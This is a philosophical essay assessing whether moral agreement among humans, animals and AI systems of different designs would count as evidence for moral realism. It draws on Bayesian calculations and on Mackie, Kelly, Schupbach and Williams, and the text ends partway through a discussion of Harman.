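# Moral agreement between differently built minds as evidence for moral realism

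## The argument from agreement between different minds

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist who says it is wrong to torture someone for fun means that it would still be wrong if everyone alive approved. Moral anti-realists deny that any moral claim is true in this way. Observations might bear on this dispute even though nobody can measure a moral fact directly.

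In *Awesome Evidence for Morality*, Hazem Hasan argues that if humans, animals and artificial minds with quite different architectures (the parts of a mind and how they work together) all arrived at the same moral views, this would be some evidence for those views and for the existence of a moral truth. Hasan leads the effective altruism group at the University of Pennsylvania. He published the essay in 2026 on his blog and on the effective altruism movement's forum.

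In an earlier essay, *When Is Pascal-Wager-esque Reasoning Sound?*, Hasan had argued that because objective morality might exist, a sensible person stays uncertain about ethics and does not commit early to one system. Almost everyone he tried this on asked what would follow if they thought objective morality doesn't exist. Someone certain of that has nothing to stay uncertain about. So Hasan set out to show only that evidence for objective morality is possible, and he offered three imaginary cases: stars in a distant galaxy that spell out an endorsement of Kant, AI "super-philosophers" of several different designs that settle on the same ethics, and minds of different architecture that share moral intuitions. He claims that somebody might one day find the last two, but not that any of the three is likely.

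This argument works against a reader who is completely certain that moral realism is false. No evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, so anyone who grants that one of these observations should raise their confidence in realism, even slightly, has granted that their confidence was above zero to begin with. It could still have been as low as one in a million. How strong the agreement would be as evidence is a separate and harder question.

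The message in the stars is the most spectacular of the three cases, and it shows where the difficulty lies. What it would mostly reveal is the opinion of whoever arranged the stars. It would support Kant only if that being had some way of getting ethics right. Agreeing minds are in the same position: their agreement is worth something to the extent that they can detect moral truth, if there is any. (The AI philosophers raise a further complication, since they would presumably give arguments. A good argument might be better evidence than the number of machines that accept it.)

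### The steps, and two conclusions

Hasan makes his case in a few conversational paragraphs. Laid out in steps, with the gaps filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. Minds of very different architecture, with different starting points, come to hold the same moral view, for example that eating animals is wrong.
2. Such agreement is more probable if there are objective moral facts than if there are none.
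3. An observation is evidence for whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.
4. So the agreement is some evidence that there are objective moral facts.
5. If there are such facts, these minds are more likely to agree that eating animals is wrong if it really is wrong than if it isn't.
6. So the agreement is also some evidence that eating animals is wrong.

Step 1 describes moral convergence, in which minds with different starting points arrive at the same moral view. If one society reasons from scripture and another from the needs of trade, and both end up condemning slavery, they have converged. Two pupils who memorised the same catechism have not converged, however closely their answers match. Step 1 is hypothetical, at least in the strong form Hasan imagines. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Hasan asserts more than he argues for.

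The conclusions in steps 4 and 6 are easy to confuse, but a reader may reasonably accept one and reject the other. Someone might think that moral truth is just whatever every reflective mind would endorse. If very different minds agreed that eating animals is wrong, that person would have excellent evidence that it is wrong but no evidence for realism, because on their view moral truth depends on what minds endorse.

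Agreement can also be caused by a real fact and still be mistaken. People in many ancient civilisations agreed that the Sun goes round the Earth. They agreed because there is a real Sun that moves relative to the observer, but their claim was false. Minds might likewise respond to a real moral fact and all misread it in the same way. Someone who suspected this could take their agreement as a sign that moral facts exist while doubting the verdict they agree on.

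### What realists and anti-realists hold

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Debate*, defines realism as the view that some moral truths are "stance independent", meaning they don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. The fact that a person has arms is stance-independent, but most people think the tastiness of ice cream isn't.

Patrick Hassan (not Hazem Hasan) gives a more detailed definition of realism in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019). It has three parts: moral judgements can be true or false, at least some of them are true, and their truth does not depend on human perceptions, attitudes or practices. This definition is convenient for classifying anti-realists, because each main form of anti-realism rejects one of the three parts.

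Expressivists drop the first. They hold that a moral sentence voices an attitude and does not describe anything, so that "torture is wrong" works something like a boo, and a boo is neither true nor false. (Many later expressivists find room for talk of moral truth, but they still start from the attitude.)

Error theorists accept the first component and reject the second. They think "torture is wrong" is meant to state an objective fact but fails because there are no such facts, much as "the witch cursed the cattle" fails because there are no witches. The usual representative is the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who opened *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) with the sentence "There are no objective values." Mizzoni, in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, reads Mackie as granting that ordinary moral judgements presuppose objective values but holding that those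 values are mythical. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind, and points out that philosophers use "error theory" for several different claims, some about all moral sentences and some only about positive ones.

Constructivists accept that some moral claims are true but reject the third component. They hold that a moral claim is true because suitably placed people would accept it, or because it follows from what people already value. On one version, torture is wrong because nobody would permit it if they had to choose rules to live under without knowing whether they would be torturer or victim.

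Hasan suggests a weaker case in which the AI philosophers can't agree on which moral theory is right but do agree that utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) is false. He counts this as evidence for moral truth as well. But error theorists also think utilitarianism is false, because they think no act is right. If the machines rejected every moral theory, their agreement would favour error theory over realism. The weaker case supports realism only if the machines reject utilitarianism while still holding that some acts really are right or wrong.

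Patrick Hassan notes that most realists add a fourth claim to the three-part definition, that people can know at least some moral truths, though realism does not strictly require it. The argument from agreement does require this claim, or something near it. If no mind could detect moral facts, those facts would give minds no reason to agree, and step 2 would fail even if realism were true.

David Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, stresses that realism is an existential thesis rather than a universal one, meaning that realists assert that *some* moral truths are perfectly objective and can allow that others are not. So agreement between different minds on a single moral claim, rather than a whole ethical system, would be enough to support realism, provided that the claim's truth was the best explanation of why they all held it.

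### The shared-bias objection

Most of the argument's difficulties come from that proviso. According to the shared-bias objection, minds may agree because something other than moral truth led them to the same views. Hasan himself raises three versions of this objection. Humans and AI systems might agree because the systems learned from human text. Humans and other animals might agree because evolution gave them the same leanings. Intelligent beings of every kind might agree because some strategies, especially cooperation, help them survive, and survival is useful for almost any goal.

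Human text and a shared evolutionary past are both common causes, single sources that produce the same view in several minds. The explanation from cooperation needs no such source. Two minds with no shared ancestor and no shared texts could each discover that cheats run out of partners, and each could come to disapprove of cheating. Choosing minds that differ more therefore weakens the explanations from text and ancestry but leaves the one from cooperation about as strong as before. Hasan brings in AI systems partly to address the worry that carbon-based life might share a bias. Including them may well address that worry, but it doesn't address the explanation from cooperation.

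His reply to all three is "maybe". He says he only asked people to move somewhat towards whatever the minds agreed on, not to become certain of it: "Convergence isn't proof. It just shifts the priors." He thinks something besides shared bias may explain the agreement when it is "unpredictable" and the minds are very different from one another.

This reply is correct but limited. Ruling out shared bias doesn't establish moral truth, because the agreement could still be a coincidence, or might result from some pressure that nobody has thought of. The reply also depends heavily on the word "unpredictable". If minds of every sort turned out to value keeping promises, the explanation from cooperation would have predicted it, and the agreement would give realists little support. If they all concluded that the strong owe a great deal to creatures who can never repay them, cooperation would be a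 much less obvious explanation. The reply suits agreements of the second kind better, and Hasan's own example, the wrongness of eating animals, is arguably one of them.

### The argument from disagreement, reversed

For most of its history the debate has run in the other direction, from disagreement to anti-realism. Tersman (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the move back to Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". (Tersman adds a caution about reading modern categories into ancient authors.)

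The best-known modern version is Mackie's. He had two main arguments against objective values, which Wiggins (2005) presents together in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*. The argument from queerness is that objective values would be very peculiar things. The argument from relativity starts from the well-known variation in moral codes between societies.

Variation in moral beliefs does little by itself to show that there are no objective values, since people have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth. Mackie argued that the variations are easier to explain "by the hypothesis that they reflect ways of life" than by supposing that people perceive objective values and mostly perceive them badly. Philosophy Level's study guide *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* illustrates this with monogamy. On this account, people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because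 they live that way, and did not adopt it because they had discovered that it is good.

Hasan's argument has the same form as Mackie's but starts from agreement instead of disagreement. Under the laws of probability, if learning that something happened should lower confidence in a theory, then learning that it hadn't happened should have raised that confidence. So a philosopher who agrees with Mackie that moral disagreement is evidence against realism must accept that its absence would have been evidence for realism. The two effects can differ in size, though. If nearly everyone, realist or not, would have expected human societies to disagree, then finding that they do is weak evidence, while finding that they don't would have been surprising and therefore strong evidence.

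But Mackie's explanation can also account for agreement. If moral codes reflect ways of life, societies that live alike should approve of the same things, and so should any minds that face the same practical problems. The shared-bias objection is in effect Mackie's hypothesis applied to agreement. A follower of Mackie would struggle to explain agreement between minds whose ways of life have almost nothing in common, which is why the difference between the minds matters so much to Hasan's case.

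One realist reply, from Prabhpal Singh, is that the argument from disagreement undermines itself. Experts disagree about metaethics (the study of what morality is) as well as about ethics, so if expert disagreement shows that a field contains no objective truth, a parallel argument would show that anti-realism is false. Realists who argue from agreement face a similar problem. If convergence supports whatever the minds converge on, then agreement among varied minds that morality is not objective would have to count in favour of anti-realism.

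Another group of realists, whom *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* calls convergentists, concede that a certain kind of moral disagreement would be a problem for them but deny that the disagreements observed so far are of that kind. Michael Smith went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As Patrick Hassan reports the argument, Smith observed that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together, and inferred that present disagreements would probably be resolved too if the parties were rational and fully informed. Smith thought the best explanation is that there are mind-independent moral facts which humans can know. Hassan disputes that inference in his paper. Smith's argument anticipated most of Hasan's by some thirty years, but it concerns only human minds, which share a biology and much of a history, and many of which have been arguing with one another for centuries.

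## When agreement counts as evidence

If ten people work a difficult sum separately and all get 138, someone who has never seen the sum can reasonably conclude that the answer is 138. If only one of them worked it out and the other nine copied, the ten answers are no better evidence than one. Kelly (2011) uses these cases in *Consensus Gentium* to explain his view that agreement supports a claim only if the claim's truth is part of the best explanation of why people agree. In the second case, copying explains the agreement whether or not 138 is correct.

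Minds that agree about ethics will usually fall between the two cases. They haven't simply copied one another, but they have things in common besides whatever access to moral truth they may have. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much evidence their agreement provides.

### Five minds and a yes-or-no question

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Someone who gives realism a probability of 0.2 puts the odds on it at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then:

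odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if realism is true, divided by its probability if realism is false. A factor above 1 raises the odds of realism, a factor below 1 lowers them, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged.

In an example with invented numbers, five minds all give the same answer to a yes-or-no moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals. If realism is true, the question has a right answer, and each mind independently finds it with probability 0.8. If realism is false, each mind answers at random.

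If realism is true, all five are right with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.32768, and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so they agree with probability 0.328. If realism is false, five random answers are all "yes" with probability 0.03125 and all "no" with the same probability, so they agree with probability 0.0625. Dividing 0.328 by 0.0625 gives a Bayes factor of about 5.2 in favor of realism.

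Suppose a common cause can also push all five minds the same way. It operates with probability 0.6 whether or not realism is true, and when it operates, it produces unanimity with probability 0.9. When it doesn't operate, the minds behave as before. The table shows the calculation for this case and for one in which the common cause operates with probability 0.1. The last column gives the updated probability of realism, starting from 0.2.

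| Probability of a common cause | Unanimity if realism is true | Unanimity if realism is false | Bayes factor | 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0.0625 | 5.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.328 = 0.385 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0625 = 0.146 | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.328 = 0.671 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.0625 = 0.565 | 1.2 | 0.23 |

In the bottom row, the common cause adds 0.54 to both probabilities, which is far more than the difference between them. The agreement is still evidence for realism, as Hasan claims, but very weak evidence.

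Several assumptions carry these results. One is the figure of 0.8. If each mind finds the moral truth with probability 0.6, five independent minds yield a factor of only 1.4, and at 0.5 they yield nothing. (Oddly, minds that are right with probability 0.2 do as well as minds that are right with probability 0.8, because they tend to be wrong together. Their agreement would be good evidence for realism and their verdict would probably be false.)

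The assumption that minds answer at random if realism is false is much more doubtful, and few anti-realists would accept it. Suppose instead that there are no moral facts, but each mind independently comes to say "wrong" with probability 0.8 because minds that say so get on better with their neighbours. Unanimity then has a probability of 0.328 on both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1. The agreement is no evidence for realism, even though no mind has copied another and no common cause has influenced them. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the related point that if two people are sure to respond to the same evidence in the same way, their matching answers count as one piece of evidence, even with no causal link between them.

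The example also assumes that the common cause is equally likely whether or not realism is true. If it operated only when realism was false, the probability of unanimity would be 0.328 if realism were true and 0.565 if it were false, so agreement would count *against* realism.

Agreement among the same five minds is far better evidence about eating animals than about realism. Assuming realism is true, each verdict of "wrong" is four times as probable if eating animals is wrong as if it isn't (0.8 against 0.2), so five such verdicts favor its being wrong by a factor of 1,024. A single verdict is no evidence for or against realism, because "wrong" and "right" are equally likely whether or not realism is true. Only the agreement among the five is evidence for it. So someone who is already a realist can learn a great deal about eating animals from agreement that would barely change a doubter's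 mind about realism.

Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has more possible answers, at least in theory. Ten people all getting 138 is impressive partly because they could have got so many other wrong numbers, whereas any two minds that get a yes-or-no question wrong automatically agree. If the moral question had ten possible answers, five minds answering at random would all match about once in ten thousand tries, and without a common cause the Bayes factor would be about 3,300. But a common cause with a probability of only 0.1 reduces it to 4.3.

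Extra minds help even less. Ten independent minds agreeing on the yes-or-no question give a factor of 55. If there is the same 0.1 chance of a common cause, and that cause would still make all ten agree nine times out of ten, the factor is about 2.0, which is lower than for five minds. Even good judges make mistakes, so when ten of them never differ, a common cause becomes the more likely explanation. Ruling out common causes would therefore strengthen an argument from agreement to realism more than adding minds would.

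### Why independence is hard to find

Simple algebra shows the appeal of independent sources. The philosopher of science William Wimsatt made the argument in 1981, and Schupbach sets out Wimsatt's reasoning in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Suppose n sources report the same result, each is wrong with probability p, and they go wrong for unrelated reasons. The probability that all of them are wrong is p to the power n, which gets smaller with every additional source because p is less than 1. With p at 0.2 and five sources, it is 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000.

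Wimsatt's figure is the chance that all the sources fail, calculated before anyone knows what they reported. Kelly points out that an observer who already knows they agree needs the probability that they are all wrong given that they gave the same answer. For five minds and a yes-or-no question, with "yes" and "no" equally likely beforehand, this is 0.00032 divided by 0.328, or about 1 in 1,000, which is still very reassuring if the sources really are independent.

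Large numbers of people can make up for poor individual judgement. Matheson, in *The Common Consent Argument*, illustrates this with the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If 250 people each have a 0.51 chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right with probability 0.62. With 10,000 people, the probability is 0.98. The theorem requires that each person is more likely to be right than wrong and that they form their opinions independently. If each person is more likely to be wrong, a bigger crowd is more likely to be mistaken.

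Matheson notes that the first condition is hard to check without assuming the answer. He suggests looking at how well people answer related questions. For example, believers disagree so much about the details of religion that people may be unreliable about religious matters in general, even if God exists. The same check would apply to moral minds. If five minds agree about eating animals but give conflicting answers to most other moral questions, 0.8 is probably too high.

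Independence is the harder condition to meet. Schupbach argues that even textbook examples of good science don't meet it. For example, one experimenter suspends pollen in water, another suspends powdered stone, and both see the grains jiggle. The experiments share a liquid, a way of suspending the grains and much of their surroundings, so a sensible scientist who learned that one was misleading would trust the other less. Humans, animals and AI systems overlap in the same way. They share the common causes that Hasan lists, and measurements show that different language models also share many of their errors.

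*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) distinguishes two senses of independence. In the first, sources differ in what they are made of or what theory they rely on, as a light microscope differs from an electron microscope. In the second, if we assume the hypothesis is true, learning one result doesn't change the probability of another, and the same holds if we assume it is false. When results are independent in the second sense and each favours the hypothesis, their Bayes factors multiply, so each new result adds support. Differences in materials or theory don't guarantee this second kind of independence.

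In the 1950s and 1960s, microscopists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it under both electron and light microscopes, and with several ways of fixing the cells. Biologists now think that preparing the samples created it. Stegenga and Menon treat the shared preparation technique as a bottleneck that all the apparently varied evidence passed through. The human text that language models are trained on could be a similar bottleneck, however much the models differ in design.

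A conclusion can still be true when all the evidence for it passes through one bottleneck. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that turned one type of bacteria into another, which suggested that genes are made of it. Critics objected that all six tests used the same purified sample, which might contain traces of protein that caused the change. The objection was good, but the hypothesis was right. Likewise, if human text explains why AI systems condemn cruelty, that shows at most that their agreement adds little to what humans already thought, and cruelty may still be wrong.

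Stegenga and Menon also show that two pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis but together count against it. In their invented murder case, half the suspects come from La Jolla in California, and a blond hair and some type A blood found at the scene must both be the murderer's. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while each figure is 40% among the others. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to a third. They admit that the case is contrived, but it shows that if one result from animals and another from machines each favour moral realism, we can't assume that the two together favour it more.

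Agreement can also support a claim without proving it. Stegenga and Menon stress that raising the probability of a claim is far from enough to justify realism about it. They mean realism about scientific entities such as atoms, but the point carries over to moral realism. They add that researchers will rarely know enough about how their sources depend on one another to be sure the mathematical conditions hold.

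### Ruling out rivals one at a time

Schupbach's response to the trouble with independence is to stop asking for it. What makes a new source useful, on his account, is that it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier sources left standing. The favoured hypothesis must lead one to expect the result from the new source, and the rival must lead one to expect its absence. The new source can resemble the old ones in every other respect. (Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, acknowledges an earlier account of this kind by the philosopher Paul Horwich.)

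His model is the work of the botanist Robert Brown. In 1827 Brown saw grains of pollen from a wildflower, *Clarkia pulchella*, moving in water. He first checked that currents and evaporation weren't moving them. To see whether the motion was peculiar to this pollen, whose grains are unusually large and cylindrical, he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. Pollen might still have moved because of some sexual drive, or because all living matter contained a vital force, so Brown tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx. He found the motion in every mineral he could grind finely enough.

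Powdered minerals in water are much like pollen in water, except that they were never alive, which was the one difference that mattered at that stage. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. Einstein explained the motion in 1905 by the agitation of molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin, reviewing all the experiments, thought that conclusion was unavoidable given the evidence.

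This suggests that Hasan's emphasis on different *architecture* is slightly misplaced. If a second language model has an unfamiliar design but was trained on much the same text as the first, its agreement can rule out the idea that the first model's design produced its moral views, but not the idea that human text did. A simple program that had never been exposed to human language, but arrived at the same view from its own experience, would come closer to ruling that out.

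Schupbach also shows that, when the hypotheses exclude one another, the support gained from a success of this kind depends on how plausible the eliminated rival was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. In another example with invented numbers, an observer who has seen some initial agreement gives realism a probability of 0.2, the human-text explanation 0.6, and all other explanations together 0.2. Then a mind that has never been exposed to human text agrees as well. If this was very unlikely under the text explanation but expected under both realism and the other explanations, the probability of the text explanation falls to nearly zero and that of realism rises to about 0.5. If the text explanation had started at 0.1 and the others at 0.7, realism would have risen only from 0.2 to about 0.22.

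But the other explanations gain as well. In the first case, their probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, as realism's does. If the benefits of cooperation are among them, ruling out human text helps that explanation as much as it helps realism. Schupbach describes the surviving hypothesis as taking over the credit of the one ruled out, which is fair when only one serious candidate survives. Brown and his successors reached that point after some eighty years of experiments. The argument from moral agreement would need another source to rule out each remaining rival, and some rivals, especially cooperation, may make the same predictions as realism for nearly every mind anyone could find.

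Harris (2025) argues for a different limit in *Robustness Reexamined*. She accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brown's experiments but denies that it covers scientific models with incompatible assumptions, such as climate simulations that represent clouds in conflicting ways. She explains why with an example in which a detective questions two rooms of people about a murder.

In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, and the rest can only guess or lie. If two people name the same suspect, the explanation can't be that both saw it, so Schupbach's method has no suitable hypothesis to confirm. But the agreement may still be good evidence. If the detective knows that one person in the room is a witness, and everyone names the same suspect, then the witness has named that suspect, whoever the witness is. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed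 to giving the same answer either way, so after the first interview the detective learns nothing by asking anyone else.

Several copies of one AI model resemble the people in Room B, while Hasan's "super-philosophers" could be more like the people in Room A. If the super-philosophers start from incompatible moral premises and all conclude that eating animals is wrong, at most one of them can have started from entirely true premises. Their agreement would still support the conclusion, provided that one of them did. But knowing that one did requires already knowing that there are moral truths, and an anti-realist thinks there may be none. Agreement of this kind therefore helps people who already accept that there are moral truths work out what is right, but it gives much less support to realism.

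Harris suggests that agreement among more models may raise confidence because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is adequate. That reasoning requires some idea of what the possible models are and how well the actual ones represent them. Nobody has much idea of either when it comes to minds. All the animals studied so far evolved on Earth, and humans built the AI systems.

### The precedent: common consent about God

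The closest precedent for the argument from moral agreement is an old argument for God's existence based on how many people believe in God. Kelly finds it in Plato's *Laws*, where a character points out that both Greeks and barbarians believe in the gods. Cicero, Seneca, Calvin and Grotius all endorsed some version of it, but modern philosophers mostly ignore it. Kelly defends a modest version, that widespread belief is significant evidence for God even if other evidence outweighs it, but says he can't reach a definitive conclusion.

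Kelly thinks the best objection to counting widespread religious belief as evidence is that believers did not reach their belief independently. Most people take their religion from parents and teachers, so the history of religion looks more like ten people copying one sum than ten people each working it out. Kelly remarks that nobody thinks the intellectual case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

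He doesn't require complete independence before agreement can count for anything. His standard is one of degree: the less independently people converge, the less their convergence is worth. A defender of the argument should admit that the actual agreement is much weaker evidence than independent agreement would have been, and then show that some independence remains. Kelly suggests two places to look. Groups that had little contact with one another arrived at similar beliefs, and many people who first took the belief from others kept it after years in which experience or reflection might have led them to drop it. He compares elementary arithmetic, which children learn from adults but which goes on seeming true for reasons that have nothing to do with who taught it. (He concedes that the persistence of religious belief is much less impressive.)

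Kelly also thinks the argument is stronger if belief in God is acquired than if it is innate, although many of the argument's traditional defenders thought the belief was innate. If everyone were born believing, evolution might have produced the belief for reasons unrelated to its truth. That explanation doesn't apply if people come to believe through their experience of the world. By the same reasoning, Hasan's case of philosophers who work their way to the same ethics is stronger than his case of minds that only share intuitions, since a shared intuition may be built in.

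*The Consensus Gentium Argument* (Meierding, 1998) puts the argument from common consent in Bayesian form. Meierding supposes that a majority of people believe in an all-powerful and all-knowing personal being. He cautiously estimates the probability of this majority belief at 0.3 if such a being exists and 0.1 if not, so the Bayes factor is 3. Someone who began with a probability of 0.5 that the being exists should raise it to 0.75.

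His reason for making the first probability higher is similar to the reasoning about the five minds. Whatever natural causes lead people to believe in God would presumably operate whether or not God exists, and a God who does exist could add to them by answering prayers or implanting the belief. A moral realist can likewise say that custom, text and ancestry would presumably push minds towards agreement whether or not there are moral facts. But a God can act on people, and it isn't obvious that a moral fact can, so the realist needs a separate argument that realism makes agreement any more likely.

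Critics of the religious argument have long offered other explanations of belief, for example that religion holds societies together or, as Freud thought, consoles people in the face of nature. Meierding replies that animals cooperate without religion, and that societies relying on help from nonexistent gods ought to have done worse than others. He also objects that the people who devised these theories already knew how widespread belief was, so it is circular to use the theories to estimate how widespread belief would be in a godless world. This objection has some force, because it is easy to invent an explanation for a fact one already knows, but it doesn't justify ignoring the explanations. If religion does bind societies together, a majority of believers is less surprising in a world without God. A critic who put the probability of such a majority without God at 0.25 instead of 0.1 would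 get a Bayes factor of 1.2, which would raise the probability that God exists from 0.5 to only 0.55.

Kelly concedes more to the critics here. He holds that a plausible rival explanation weakens the support that agreement gives, even if nobody has evidence that the rival is correct. His example is the theory of evolution, which made the fitness of plants and animals to their surroundings weaker evidence for a designer simply by offering another explanation for it. But he also thinks that if the rival is the only thing that stops agreement from being evidence, any reason to doubt the rival restores some of that support. The same applies to the shared-bias objection, so critics who raise it have to defend their particular explanations.

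### When minds fail to agree

The rule linking disagreement and agreement applies to realists as well as to followers of Mackie. If agreement between different minds would raise a person's credence in realism, failure to agree must lower it.

Before the minds answer, a person's credence in moral realism must equal the average of their possible later credences, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A person who starts at 0.2 and considers five independent minds expects unanimity with probability 0.116, and unanimity would raise their credence to 0.57. A lack of unanimity must therefore lower their credence, or the average would exceed 0.2. It lowers it only to 0.15 because they already gave that outcome a probability of 0.884.

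"Failure to agree" covers quite different results, however. For the five independent minds they are:

| Result | Probability if realism is true | Probability if realism is false | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 0.328 | 0.0625 | 5.2 |
| Four against one | 0.416 | 0.3125 | 1.3 |
| Three against two | 0.256 | 0.625 | 0.41 |

A lone dissenter leaves the evidence slightly in favour of realism, while an almost even split more than halves the odds on it.

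When a common cause operates with probability 0.6, unanimity multiplies the odds on realism by 1.2 and a lack of unanimity divides them by 1.3, so disagreement becomes the stronger evidence. If five language models had learned from much the same text, their agreement about eating animals would be very weak evidence for realism, and disagreement despite what they share would be somewhat stronger evidence against it.

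Because failures to agree count too, we also need to know how many questions the minds answered. Five minds answering yes-or-no questions at random will be unanimous on any one question with probability 0.0625, but over twenty unrelated questions they will be unanimous at least once with probability 0.72. If someone reports only the question on which the minds agreed, the Bayes factor will seem to be 5.2, but the factor for at least one unanimous answer in twenty is about 1.4.

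Realists may want to explain disagreement by saying that the minds were too biased or too ignorant to find the moral truth. That may well be so, but it would also make agreement weaker evidence for realism. If each mind's chance of being right is 0.6, disagreement among the five barely lowers the odds of realism, multiplying them by 0.97, but agreement would have multiplied them by only 1.4.

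## Whether moral facts would explain the agreement

In the example of the five minds, each mind had a 0.8 chance of finding the moral truth if realism was true. This assumes that moral facts, if there are any, influence what minds come to believe. If they don't, agreement is no more probable with moral facts than without them, and the Bayes factor is 1 however varied the minds are.

Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that moral facts could not explain agreement the way physical facts do. When scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that the answer "represents how things are". Williams allowed that people might one day converge on an ethical outlook too, but he thought that this could never be the right explanation for convergence on general ethical questions.

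Suppose two civilisations that have never met both measure the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's, and both get about 1,836. The obvious explanation is that the ratio really is about 1,836. If both civilisations condemn theft, they may do so only because both have property and neighbours.

### The absolute conception

Williams wanted to explain what "how things are" means without just repeating what people currently believe. He proposed the "absolute conception" of the world, a description that any investigators might arrive at, even if they were very different from humans. It would include mass and electric charge but not the greenness of grass, because creatures with other eyes might have no concept of green. Williams didn't restrict knowledge to the absolute conception, so people can still know that grass is green. But he expected the absolute conception to help explain such local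 knowledge, much as the physics of light and the biology of the eye help explain why grass looks green to us.

Like Williams, Hasan asks what very different minds could all discover. Williams answers that they could all discover scientific truths. In *Realism and the Absolute Conception*, Moore (2009) accordingly explains Williams's opposition to realism about ethics by contrasting it with his acceptance of realism about science.

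Williams was willing to say that people have some moral knowledge when they apply what he called thick concepts. These are concepts such as "coward", "brutality" and "gratitude", which describe what someone did and also give people reasons to act. People who share a thick concept can usually agree on whether it applies, and they will take the word back if they learn that they had the facts wrong. But when they ask whether they ought to live by the concept at all, they have to use very general words such as "right", and he thought the world does not guide the use of those words in the same way.

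The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that a society that loses a thick concept loses the knowledge that went with it. Williams concluded that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. If he was right, AI super-philosophers, who would reflect more than anyone ever has, might know less about ethics than an unreflective person.

Williams used colour to show what is missing in ethics. Science can explain why people see grass as green, and people can accept the explanation and still trust their eyes, because it shows how colour vision gives them reliable information about physical things. An explanation of why a society prizes chastity, say, would show how the concept helps its members find their way around their social world. It wouldn't show that their social world is better than others, which is what a person who doubts the value of chastity wants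 to know. Williams added that when ethical outlooks conflict, nobody has a credible account of how one side came to be in error, while there are "too many credible explanations of other kinds".

He found only one form of ethical objectivity intelligible at this general level, an ethics grounded in human nature. Facts about what humans need might show that a certain kind of life is best for them, and people might then converge on living it. He doubted that this would succeed, because human needs are compatible with so many ways of life. Even if it did, the result would be an ethics for humans. It would cover extraterrestrials only through rules of mutual restraint that "might figure in a nonaggression treaty", and the explanation from cooperation already predicts such rules.

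### Putnam's and Heal's replies

In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Hilary Putnam uses the notion of convergence to attack the idea of an absolute conception. Investigators converge when they come to believe the same thing, so saying that they have converged requires saying what their beliefs are about. Physics can predict which marks and noises people will make, but it can't explain how those marks and noises describe anything. Williams accepted that meaning doesn't reduce to physics. An absolute conception that contains only physics therefore leaves out the fact that anyone has converged on it, and Putnam argues that if Williams adds meaning to the conception, he no longer has grounds for excluding values.

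Putnam and Williams continued to argue about this. In *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'philosophy as a humanistic discipline'* (2001), Putnam denied accusing Williams of thinking that people can describe the world without concepts, and said the central issue was the point about convergence. In *Bernard Williams*, Thomas defends Williams against the related charge that he must believe in a "ready-made" world that imprints itself on our minds.

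Putnam also thinks that facts and values are too entangled for Williams's division to hold. The Aztecs sacrificed people partly because they believed that supernatural beings would otherwise be angry. On Putnam's reading, Williams lets us call that belief false but not call the Aztec way of life wrong, even though the practice and the belief depended on each other. Putnam sees no good reason to treat the two judgments differently.

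If these arguments work, they remove Williams's reason for thinking that moral facts *cannot* explain agreement, but they don't show that moral facts do explain it. Williams's remark about the many other explanations doesn't depend on the absolute conception, and it is the part of his case that most weakens Hasan's.

Heal (1989), in *Ethics and the Absolute Conception*, finds Williams's case unclear and incomplete, and thinks it gives no cogent reason to abandon hope of rational convergence in ethics. She also points out that Williams distinguishes the objective from the real. A judgement is objective if we can defensibly hope that people will rationally converge on it. It is about something real only if it concerns a thing that exists "out there" and has causal effects on us. So rational minds could converge on a moral judgement without any moral fact having affected them.

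### Harman, Sturgeon and the burning cat

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman asked in 1977 whether moral facts explain any belief at all. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes his example of a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails. The best explanation of what the physicist sees is that a proton went through the chamber. Now suppose someone turns a corner, finds children setting fire to a cat, and judges at once that they are doing wrong. Harman argued that we can explain that judgement by referring to the children, the cat and the onlooker's upbringing, without adding that the act really is wrong.

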